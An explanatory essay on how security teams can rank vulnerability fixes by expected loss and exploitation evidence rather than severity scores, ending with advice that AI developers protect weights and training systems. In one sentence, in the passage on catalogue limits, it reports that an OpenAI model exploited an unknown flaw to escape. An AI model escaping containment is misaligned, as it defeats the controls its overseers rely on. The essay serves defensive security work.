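A team that can't fix every flaw needs a rule for choosing which ones to fix. Many teams rank flaws by severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Expected loss depends on both how much damage an attack could do and how likely it is, but severity mainly reflects the potential damage.

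Suppose flaw A could cost a company $1 million and flaw B could cost it $100,000. Attackers somewhere in the world are already exploiting B but not A. Assume that A has the average 1.4% chance of being exploited at all, and that an exploited flaw has a 10% chance of being used against this company. The expected cost of A is then 1.4% × 10% × $1 million, or $1,400, and the expected cost of B is 10% × $100,000, or $10,000. The company should repair B first, although it is only a tenth as severe.

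Severity labels are also becoming less useful for ranking flaws. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 flaws. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, and attackers had exploited one. KIberblick quotes an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Ratings that put nine tenths of flaws at the top of the scale are even less useful for choosing what to fix first than NIST's, which put 44% there.

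The US government has built this reasoning into a rule. A directive that CISA issued in June 2026 bases the deadline for fixing each flaw on four questions: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether CISA's catalogue lists the flaw as exploited, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. In the worst case, an agency must fix the flaw within three days and also check whether someone has already broken in. By comparison, RAND's lowest security level allows two weeks for most updates. The directive binds only federal agencies, but KIberblick recommends the four questions to any team.

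Fast repair matters because attackers learn from published flaws. According to Greig, Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch repaired. An AI agent run by a security firm found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and one group was exploiting it within four days of publication. Five more were doing so within a week. VulnCheck puts the median time from publication to first known attack at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Half of the exploited flaws are attacked sooner than the median, and a monthly repair meeting would come too late for some of them.

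Relying on evidence of exploitation has an obvious weakness because somebody has to be attacked first. The flaw that OpenAI's model used to escape was unknown, so no catalogue could have listed it. Catalogues also cover products that many organisations use, so a flaw in an interface that a developer wrote for its own model weights will probably never appear in one, however dangerous it is. The 1.4% average describes attackers in general, not a foreign intelligence service that has chosen one company.

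The value of the asset can also reverse the order. If the first flaw in the example were in the server that stores the company's best model, and an attack could cost $50 million, the flaw's expected cost would rise to $70,000, seven times that of the flaw already under attack. An AI developer could therefore keep two queues. In one, it would repair flaws in ordinary software according to exposure and known attacks. For the other, it would reserve some engineers for the few systems that protect its weights, training data and test environments. It should fix serious flaws in those systems without waiting for an attack elsewhere.
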